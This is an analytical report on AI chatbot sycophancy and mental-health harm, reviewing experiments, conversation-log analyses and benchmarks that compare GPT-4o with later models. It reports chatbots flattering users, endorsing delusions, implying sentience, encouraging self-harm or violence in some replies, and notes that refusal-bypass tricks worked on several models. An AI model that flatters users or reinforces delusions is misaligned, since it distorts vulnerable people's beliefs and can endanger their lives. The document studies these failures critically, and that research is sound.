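The two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people preferred less sycophancy to more. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided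 without a chatbot, after talking with an ordinary one, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was somewhat sycophantic: 62% of the arguments it raised supported the way the person was leaning. It still moved people away from their first inclination, shrinking the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy also improved on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% supporting arguments, removed most of this moderating effect but didn't make people more extreme than those who decided alone.

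Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less likely to ask for it again, though this difference is statistically weak. The researchers carried out some of these choices, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. In this experiment, following users' preferences would have given them better advice.

The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with the quarrel experiments. Many of the decisions involved real money, and participants had no personal history with them. People estimating a tax bill want to get it right, but people who have just fallen out with a friend may mostly want support. The studies also made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophancy with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared high sycophancy with moderate sycophancy.

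Kirk and colleagues found a similar limit for warmth. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing, and the warmest version was less popular. When they placed 100 existing models on the same scale, the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the most appealing level. These results suggest that deferring to user preferences in training wouldn't keep making chatbots more flattering. But it would give companies little reason to make them less sycophantic than they already are, and they already seem very sycophantic when giving personal advice.

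### From mild effects to serious harm

These experiments don't show people knowingly choosing harm, because the participants didn't know how the researchers had set up the chatbots, and many mistook sycophancy for objectivity. Their preferences might change if they knew. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026, is designed to vary when participants learn the correct answers to the questions that they and the AI have been answering. If participants still preferred agreement after learning the answers, that would be much stronger evidence that people want it despite its drawbacks.

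Most of the outcomes are also self-reported attitudes and intentions. A person who feels less willing to apologise on the day of an experiment may apologise a week later, or after a friend objects. The letters that Cheng and colleagues analysed are closer to behaviour, and the difference was large, but writing a letter for researchers is easier than sending one. The safest conclusion is that approval is a poor measure of benefit when people ask about their own conflicts or opinions, though it seems to work reasonably well for decisions like those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

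People who seek out a particular chatbot might be more susceptible than average, or they might know how to discount its praise. There is a little evidence that they aren't more susceptible. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first inclination more than others did, and people didn't seek advice more often on the decisions where AI made them more extreme. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with weaker social ties. But both studies recruited from the general population, so their results are weak evidence about someone who returns to a chatbot during a manic episode, as Michael Lines did.

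Even if it were ethical to provoke rare harm, experiments this size would be too small to detect it. Suppose that a sycophantic chatbot caused a psychiatric crisis in one user in 10,000 over a month. If all 2,000 people in a trial used that chatbot, the expected number of cases would be 0.2, so most such trials would have none. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 crises. The finding that average wellbeing didn't change is therefore good evidence about the typical user, but it can't rule out serious harm to a small minority. Detecting such a rate would take records from far more people than any of these researchers recruited.

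## What do large samples of real conversations show?

Companies that run chatbots have enough conversation records to detect rare harm, and two of them have published analyses. Anthropic's analysis compares what happened in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to how users rated them, which tests whether a company can safely follow user approval. It doesn't cover GPT-4o, so it can't show how dangerous that model was. OpenAI's analyses estimate how many ChatGPT users are in distress.

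### Three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy and human feedback.

Anthropic illustrates the three kinds with a user who is having trouble in a relationship and asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may come to believe something untrue about the partner. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace a value the user actually holds. If Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, the user has done something they might not have done alone and may regret.

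To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This check is lenient because the scale has only four levels and a mild case rated as moderate counts as a success, so the rates are rough.

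Severe potential was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or stalked, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". In another, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or gods, as GPT-4o allegedly did with Michael Lines. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases involving beliefs daily if its replies and users resembled Claude's.

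The risk was higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who, like Austin Gordon, mostly talks to a chatbot about their life.

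Claude seldom pushed these distortions on people who hadn't invited them. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer. When users' beliefs were at risk, it was most often because Claude validated what they already thought, and much less often because it made something up. This deference occurred mostly with recent models from Anthropic, not OpenAI. But a chatbot can write a break-up message at a user's request without flattering them, which is one reason Anthropic seems right that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

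### Approval and regret

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this average.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect. For beliefs, the signs were that a user had adopted a false idea or acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. For actions, a typical case was a user who sent a message that Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". (These phrases come from automated summaries and may not be anyone's exact words.)

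| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, December sample | Signs that it took effect, December sample | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where it seemed to have taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% of conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% of conversations | Above average | Well below average |

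The low approval for distorted value judgments comes entirely from cases in the rated conversations, since the researchers found none in the December sample.

People seem to rate this kind of help lower once they regret it, partly because of how the researchers found the cases. They often identified distorted actions and value judgments by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that Claude made them do something stupid will naturally give a thumbs-down. They identified distorted beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them. The drop in approval is therefore weak evidence that most people who act on a chatbot's advice come to regret it, though it is better evidence that those who do regret it give lower ratings.

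More worryingly, most people who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, and their approval stayed high. Someone who sends a bad message soon sees the recipient's response, but someone convinced that colleagues are spying on them may never get such a clear correction, or may take it as further proof. Thumbs feedback can therefore give a company some warning about advice that turns out badly, but very little about delusions, which were central to the cases of Lines, Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg.

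Even the warning about actions is incomplete, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Many people who regret sending a message will never go back to tell the chatbot. If Brooks had given a thumbs-up in the first week of his delusion, OpenAI could not have learned from it how he felt at the end.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may pick the ones that went unusually well or badly. The ratings also don't show which part of a conversation pleased the user. Suppose Claude tells a man that his brother is a narcissist and then helps him write an excellent job application. He gives a thumbs-up for the application, and the analysis counts it as approval of a conversation that may have distorted his view of his brother.

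Timing may also explain some of the extra approval. The share of rated conversations with a thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations over roughly the same period, especially from June 2025. However, Sharma and colleagues compared approval of the conversations with this potential to a single average for the whole period. If every conversation with moderate or severe potential had come from June or later, timing alone would have put their approval rate about three percentage points above that average.

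Disempowerment potential rose after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it, and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed. It is still evidence against assuming that a company's newer models are always safer in this respect.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who talk to Claude about their relationships might give generous ratings whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every topic, which makes this explanation less likely, but someone who wants to be told they are right may still rate replies differently from someone discussing the same subject with an open mind. The safest conclusion is that people don't generally rate a conversation lower because of its disempowerment potential. The data don't show that they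 would have liked a more careful reply less.

The researchers came closer to that comparison by testing a preference model, which scores replies and is of the kind used to train chatbots. Anthropic had trained it to give higher scores to replies that were helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers used an AI model to write 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, then generated 32 possible replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model therefore sometimes scored disempowering replies above others, but less consistently than the thumbs feedback would suggest. Training a chatbot with it probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but wouldn't solve it either.

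In one of these conversations, it was one o'clock and a tired user who hadn't eaten and had a report due at five asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Two possible replies both recommended eating first. The one that simply told the user what to do scored 0.838, while the one that ended by asking what sounded more doable scored −0.139. The researchers' classifier labeled the first reply disempowering, but telling a hungry person to have lunch seems to do little harm. If the classifier labeled replies in real conversations the same way, some of the extra approval may have gone to replies that served people well.

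### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The newsletter Platformer, using a figure of 800 million weekly users, calculated that this is 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

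These estimates are sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches four of them but wrongly flags three of the other 9,995. The detector wrongly flags only about one healthy user in 3,300, but nearly half of the people it flags are healthy, and the estimated rate is 0.07% instead of 0.05%. A detector can also miss people, so the true number could be higher or lower than 560,000.

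Any product with 800 million users will have many who experience psychosis or mania, so even an accurate count of them wouldn't measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. To tell whether ChatGPT adds to that number, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

OpenAI published the estimates in October 2025, when free users could get only GPT-5, so most of the people it counted were probably using the newer model. It gave no separate figure for subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o. If people in distress were especially drawn to GPT-4o, the rate among those subscribers could have been much higher than 0.07%. Only OpenAI has the records to calculate that rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot programme,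 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage.

### Why the heaviest users fared worst

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of whether heavier use goes with worse wellbeing. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used 4,076 survey responses collected in November 2024 from randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode and from people who used it exceptionally heavily. Only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend, though the heavy users were slightly more likely to. They were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, nine months before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o.

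The researchers also ran automated checks for emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users almost never showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use therefore does not imply emotional use, and a company that looked only at its average user would miss the heavy users who often have emotional conversations.

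*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study in full. Researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and were more likely to use it compulsively. Among the tenth who used it most, socialising fell significantly and dependence rose significantly.

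This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. Loneliness could just as easily have led to heavier use. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

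Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the season. More than half of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete the study, and those who stayed may have reacted differently to the chatbot from those who left.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. After adjusting for time spent, they were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. However, the adjustment removes any harm that arises because an engaging chatbot keeps people talking for longer, which is one of the main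 ways a chatbot that people like could be bad for them.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence on causation because it randomly assigned people to a longer or shorter break from AI assistants. It found only a small fall in loneliness. Some of the link between heavy use and loneliness may therefore be causal, but the effect on a typical regular user is probably small. Neither study included much use like that in the lawsuits. The heaviest user in the month-long study averaged 28 minutes a day, while Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day during his three weeks of delusion.

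### Logs from people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had already come to harm. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, though the researchers couldn't identify the model nine participants had used.

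An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. However, one of their six signs of sycophancy was restating what the user had said, which good listeners also do. This appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots also showed more troubling signs, describing users or their ideas as having great significance in 37.5% of their messages and implying that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%.

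After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was about seven times as likely to express it in one of the next three messages, and about four times as likely to imply that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest.

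The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged them from harming themselves or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users also expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

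The researchers read every message that the AI model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. Of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts, only 82 contained them. The sample was chosen because something had gone wrong, so real cases should be much easier to find there than among hundreds of millions of ordinary users. OpenAI's estimates also rely on automated detection, so these errors are a good reason to treat them as rough.

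These logs can't show how common delusional conversations are, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no ordinary conversations for comparison. If GPT-4o flattered most of its users about as often as it flattered these 19, sycophancy alone wouldn't explain why these 19 became delusional and others didn't.

Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in GPT-5 chats as well as GPT-4o chats, although they had too few GPT-5 chats to compare the models. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals into 677 test conversations and had current chatbots write the next replies. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. The test starts with a delusional conversation already under way, so it can't show whether one would have developed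 with these chatbots from an ordinary first message.

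## Was GPT-4o measurably less safe than its replacements?

Newer chatbots can also reinforce delusions, so choosing GPT-4o added risk only if it was worse than the models its users could have used instead. Most direct comparisons found that it was worse. Its successors flatter users less, endorse far fewer delusions and are better at noticing when somebody is in danger. But GPT-5 was much less safe when OpenAI launched it in August 2025 than it was two months later, and one comparison found that a newer model gave slightly riskier advice than GPT-4o.

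### GPT-5 in August and October 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the most recent GPT-4o with its direct successor, gpt-5-main. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the new model, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less by using a measure of sycophancy as a reward signal. If it used the same measure in these tests, the figures may overstate the improvement. The new model also gave 44% fewer replies with a major factual error, which matters to people who, like Bowen Wan, ask for medical advice.

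Known tricks for getting around refusals worked about equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-5-main. GPT-5-main was significantly more likely to produce threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity.

The first GPT-5 was only modestly better than GPT-4o on mental health. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August, said GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies during mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Later updates improved the model much more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the 15 August version kept within OpenAI's rules 27% of the time, and the 3 October version 93%. For emotional reliance, the figure rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built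 these tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the August scores don't show how the model did in ordinary conversations. OpenAI published no GPT-4o scores for these tests.

These dates affect how much risk Austin Gordon took on by choosing GPT-4o. He rejected GPT-5 within days of its launch, when its safety advantage was smallest. The much safer version came out five days before he opened the conversation that preceded his death. A subscriber who tried GPT-5 in August and never went back would not have seen the improvement.

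OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the October version's replies with GPT-4o's. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer about emotional reliance, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A fall from 40% to 19% and a fall from 4% to 1.9% are both reductions of about 52%, but the first would prevent ten times as many undesirable replies.

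One outside test had the opposite result. The Guardian (2025) reported on 14 October that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts to each model and counted 63 harmful replies from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. A difference of 11 replies in 120 could easily arise by chance, and the group may have tested GPT-5 before the October update. The result is still a reason to doubt that the first GPT-5 was safer in every kind of risky conversation.

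### Better at spotting a crisis, slightly worse at advice

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users complained that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. A clinical psychologist designed the scripts, each with ten user messages. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI system then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several measures.

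| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | Not significant |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Newer models better |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Newer models worse |
| Appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | Not significant |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | Not significant |

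GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-5-mini at some dangerous moments, which the averages don't show. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o missed the crisis in two of the five runs, and its score for crisis detection averaged 3.6 at the second and third messages. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's was still 9.87.

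GPT-5-mini fell furthest behind GPT-4o in a script about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68. The scoring penalises a chatbot for answering questions better left to a professional, so a lower score can mean that the model gave dangerous advice or only that it offered more help.

Keeman and Keeman write that GPT-4o consistently directed people to a doctor when they asked about stopping medication. But Wan kept asking until ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking hers. Keeman and Keeman's test used a script of ten fixed messages, which can't show what a model does when a user keeps pressing for hours or days.

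Small differences in the study's results are hard to trust because Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring system, and the researchers hadn't yet checked its scores against those of human experts. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI lists as the successor to o4-mini, rather than the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### Delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison closest to a subscriber's actual choice. Kimi K2, another AI model, played a trusting user with unusual ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and ran 14 conversations of 20 exchanges with each model. They graded every reply by counting harmful and protective behaviours, each weighted from 1 to 3 by strength.

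Harmful behaviours averaged 7.40 per reply for GPT-4o and 2.26 for GPT-5. Scores fell by 70% for reinforcing delusions and by about half for sycophancy. Protective behaviours increased much less. GPT-5 seldom pushed back against the user, and it suggested outside help about as often as GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o made most of these suggestions early, while GPT-5 made more of them as the conversation went on and the user presumably needed them more.

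The size of the difference depended on the subject. GPT-4o's protective behaviours outweighed its harmful ones in three of the five conversations whose opening message suggested mania or psychosis, but the harmful ones outweighed the protective ones in all five that opened with a conspiracy theory. GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o in open-ended intellectual discussions. There were very few of these, but they most resemble the conversations in which Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery.

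GPT-4o scored much worse through the API, at 12.70 for harmful behaviours. OpenAI's practice of redirecting sensitive messages to GPT-5 may explain part of the difference. Someone who used GPT-4o through another company's app may not have had that protection.

Other benchmarks published in 2026 also found that GPT-4o responded worse to delusions than later OpenAI models did. 404 Media describes a test in which a user believes that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers tested models at the first message, after 50 exchanges and after 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worst, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

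*DelusionEval* covers more models. It has each chatbot write the next reply in real conversations that had become delusional. The table shows how often each one endorsed a delusion and how it responded when users had expressed suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o, and the others are newer.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
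| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

GPT-5.4 was much safer than GPT-4o on all three measures. But the older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions half as often as GPT-4o, which fits Sam Nelson's experience with an earlier ChatGPT. Grok 4.20 endorsed them far more often than GPT-4o, so a person who left GPT-4o for another company's newest model could have ended up with a more dangerous chatbot.

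### Expected failures in 10,000 risky conversations

The expected number of failures is a model's failure rate multiplied by the number of times it could fail. Suppose 10,000 conversations each reach one point like those in *DelusionEval*, where the next reply could endorse a delusion.

- GPT-4o: 10,000 × 0.367 = 3,670 expected failures
- GPT-5.4: 10,000 × 0.012 = 120 expected failures

Using the newer model would prevent 3,550 of these replies. A real conversation may reach many such points, which would raise both totals and reduce the ratio between them. If each conversation had ten, and a failure at one didn't affect the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, where *p* is the failure rate. About 9,900 of the 10,000 conversations with GPT-4o would then include an endorsed delusion, compared with about 1,100 with GPT-5.4. In practice, fewer conversations would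 be affected, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to build on it, so failures probably cluster in the same conversations.

These totals overstate how often chatbots fail in most risky conversations, because the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot had already endorsed a delusion. GPT-5.4's rate of 1.2% is also imprecise, because it represents only about six replies in this part of the test. The test counts a bad reply as a failure, though many bad replies do no lasting damage.

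ChatGPT subscribers never had a choice between these two models, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026 and the GPT-5.4 version in the test dates from March. The calculation applies to people who use GPT-4o through the API, which still offers the November 2024 version that *DelusionEval* tested. For subscribers in late 2025, the threefold difference that Kirgis and colleagues found is more relevant.

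### Weaknesses that remained in GPT-5

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), MIT researchers Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues simulated mental health crises to find where chatbots fail. They started from 18 reported cases of harm and varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. In each scenario, the user's condition worsened in stages. An AI model judged whether each chatbot reply made further harm more or less likely.

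GPT-5's replies helped in 86.7% of cases on average, far more than those of the three other models. It did best on depression, at 95.4%, and worst on addiction, at 71.6%. The addiction scenarios include people who can't stop talking to a chatbot, a problem close to the attachment that many people formed with GPT-4o. GPT-5 also did worse at the first signs of distress than in severe crises, and 20.8% of its replies to those first signs made matters worse.

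Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab found GPT-5 "significantly improved", but the published study didn't include GPT-4o. The study shows that GPT-5 did well, but not how much better it was than the model it replaced. GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios and the users' messages, and a smaller version of it graded the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5 over the other models.

Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in an October 2025 review. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition, while GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. But GPT-5 couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

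Common Sense Media (2025) still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. Alerts to parents about self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late, and ChatGPT often ended its replies with an offer to do more. The following month, after four months of tests that included GPT-5, the group and the Stanford lab advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT and its main rivals had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed other mental health conditions.

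British clinical psychologists found similar problems in adults' conversations. Macao News' *ChatGPT-5 encourages delusions and risky behaviours in some people, study finds* (2025) reports that the free version of ChatGPT-5 struggled to recognise textbook cases of serious mental illness in tests with King's College London. These reviews show that moving to GPT-5 would have reduced, but not removed, the risk for someone like Gordon.

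### Long conversations and changing versions

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. A chatbot might mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused to give. By October, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. *DelusionEval* found that length still mattered in 2026. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of replies, and in 41% when 350 earlier messages were added before the test conversations.

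The difference between the old and new models doesn't necessarily shrink in long conversations, because GPT-4o may deteriorate at least as much as its replacements. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions about equally in the first few exchanges but diverged sharply in the second half. A test that stopped after three messages would have missed most of GPT-5's advantage.

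Nobody has compared the models over conversations nearly as long as those in the lawsuits. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes an unusually long simulation, in which a stressed and isolated user slides toward psychosis over a month. The simulation sent each of 15 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, 30 messages at a rate of one a day, while Wan exchanged thousands a month. Most of these tests also leave out ChatGPT's ability to draw on stored details from a user's earlier chats.

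Versions of a model with the same name can differ as much as separate models do. In the original conversations behind *DelusionEval*, most of them with GPT-4o, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 85% of replies. When the researchers ran the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same messages, it did so in 37%. Part of the drop was inevitable, because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. But ChatGPT's hidden instructions, its memory and the 2025 updates to GPT-4o may also have made the chatbot people used worse than the one tested.

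GPT-5 also changed between August and October, although its name in the API stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results with an August test of GPT-5 through the API that used the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model's harmful behaviours outweighed its protective ones by about ten to one. By October, the protective behaviours were well ahead.

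## Do the cases prove that the model caused the harm?

GPT-4o did worse than its successors on most safety tests, but some of its users would have died or fallen ill whichever model they had used. The known cases are too few and too selectively reported to show that GPT-4o raised the rate of such deaths. A transcript can still be good evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, and that evidence is stronger in Bowen Wan's case than in Austin Gordon's.

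### How many deaths to expect by chance

About 14 in every 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Subscribers could choose GPT-4o over GPT-5 for about six months. Journalists' estimates of how many people were still using it range from 100,000 to 800,000. If the model had no effect on anyone, the expected number of suicides among its users in that time would be:

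- 100,000 users: 100,000 × 14/100,000 × ½ = 7
- 800,000 users: 800,000 × 14/100,000 × ½ = 56

The actual number would vary by chance, so the table shows the range it would fall within at least 95% of the time. It also shows the number to expect if GPT-4o doubled the risk.

| Users | Expected with no effect | Usual range | Expected if the risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 2 to 13 | 14 |
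| 800,000 | 56 | about 42 to 71 | 112 |

Gordon's death is the only identified suicide of someone who had chosen GPT-4o over its replacement. Both estimates predict more than one suicide even if GPT-4o had no effect, so this death can't establish an added risk. It can't rule one out either, because other deaths may not have led to a lawsuit or press coverage. If GPT-4o had doubled the risk, between 7 and 56 more people would have died, and most of their families might never have looked at a chat log.

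A complete count of deaths would help, but it might not be enough to show whether the model raised the risk. With 100,000 users, a doubled risk would still produce a number of deaths within the usual range almost half the time. With 800,000 users, a doubling would be unmistakable, but a 10% increase would add only five or six deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

These figures are rough. The estimates of users come from January 2026 alone, and more people will have used the model at some point over the six months. Many ChatGPT users live outside the United States, and the worldwide suicide rate is lower, at about 9 per 100,000. But the American rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide, so the rate among adults is somewhat higher.

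A transcript that mentions suicide isn't surprising in itself. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If that rate applied to people who chose GPT-4o, 150 to 1,200 of them would show such signs each week. Some people who would have died by suicide anyway would have mentioned it to whichever chatbot they used.

### Why distressed people may have preferred GPT-4o

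Suppose researchers counted every death and found that people who chose GPT-4o died by suicide at twice the usual rate. The model might still have had no effect, because people in distress may be more likely to prefer a chatbot that validates them (a selection effect).

A small amount of self-selection by high-risk users could produce a large difference in suicide rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of subscribers are at high risk, with a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, and the rest have a rate of 9. The overall rate is about 14. If high-risk subscribers were four times as likely as others to choose GPT-4o, they would make up nearly 4% of its users. The rate among its users would then be about 28 per 100,000, twice the overall rate, even if the model harmed nobody.

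Selection could also hide harm that the model causes. People who choose GPT-4o have to pay for it, and those who can afford a subscription may be at lower risk than those who can't. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which tendency is stronger.

Reverse causation is a related problem. A person whose life gets worse for some other reason may talk to the chatbot more, and the heavier use can look like the cause of the decline. Wan's seizures had returned before she first used ChatGPT, so her thousands of messages a month were probably partly a result of illness and isolation. Alice Carrier's alleged messages about suicide likewise began before GPT-4o existed.

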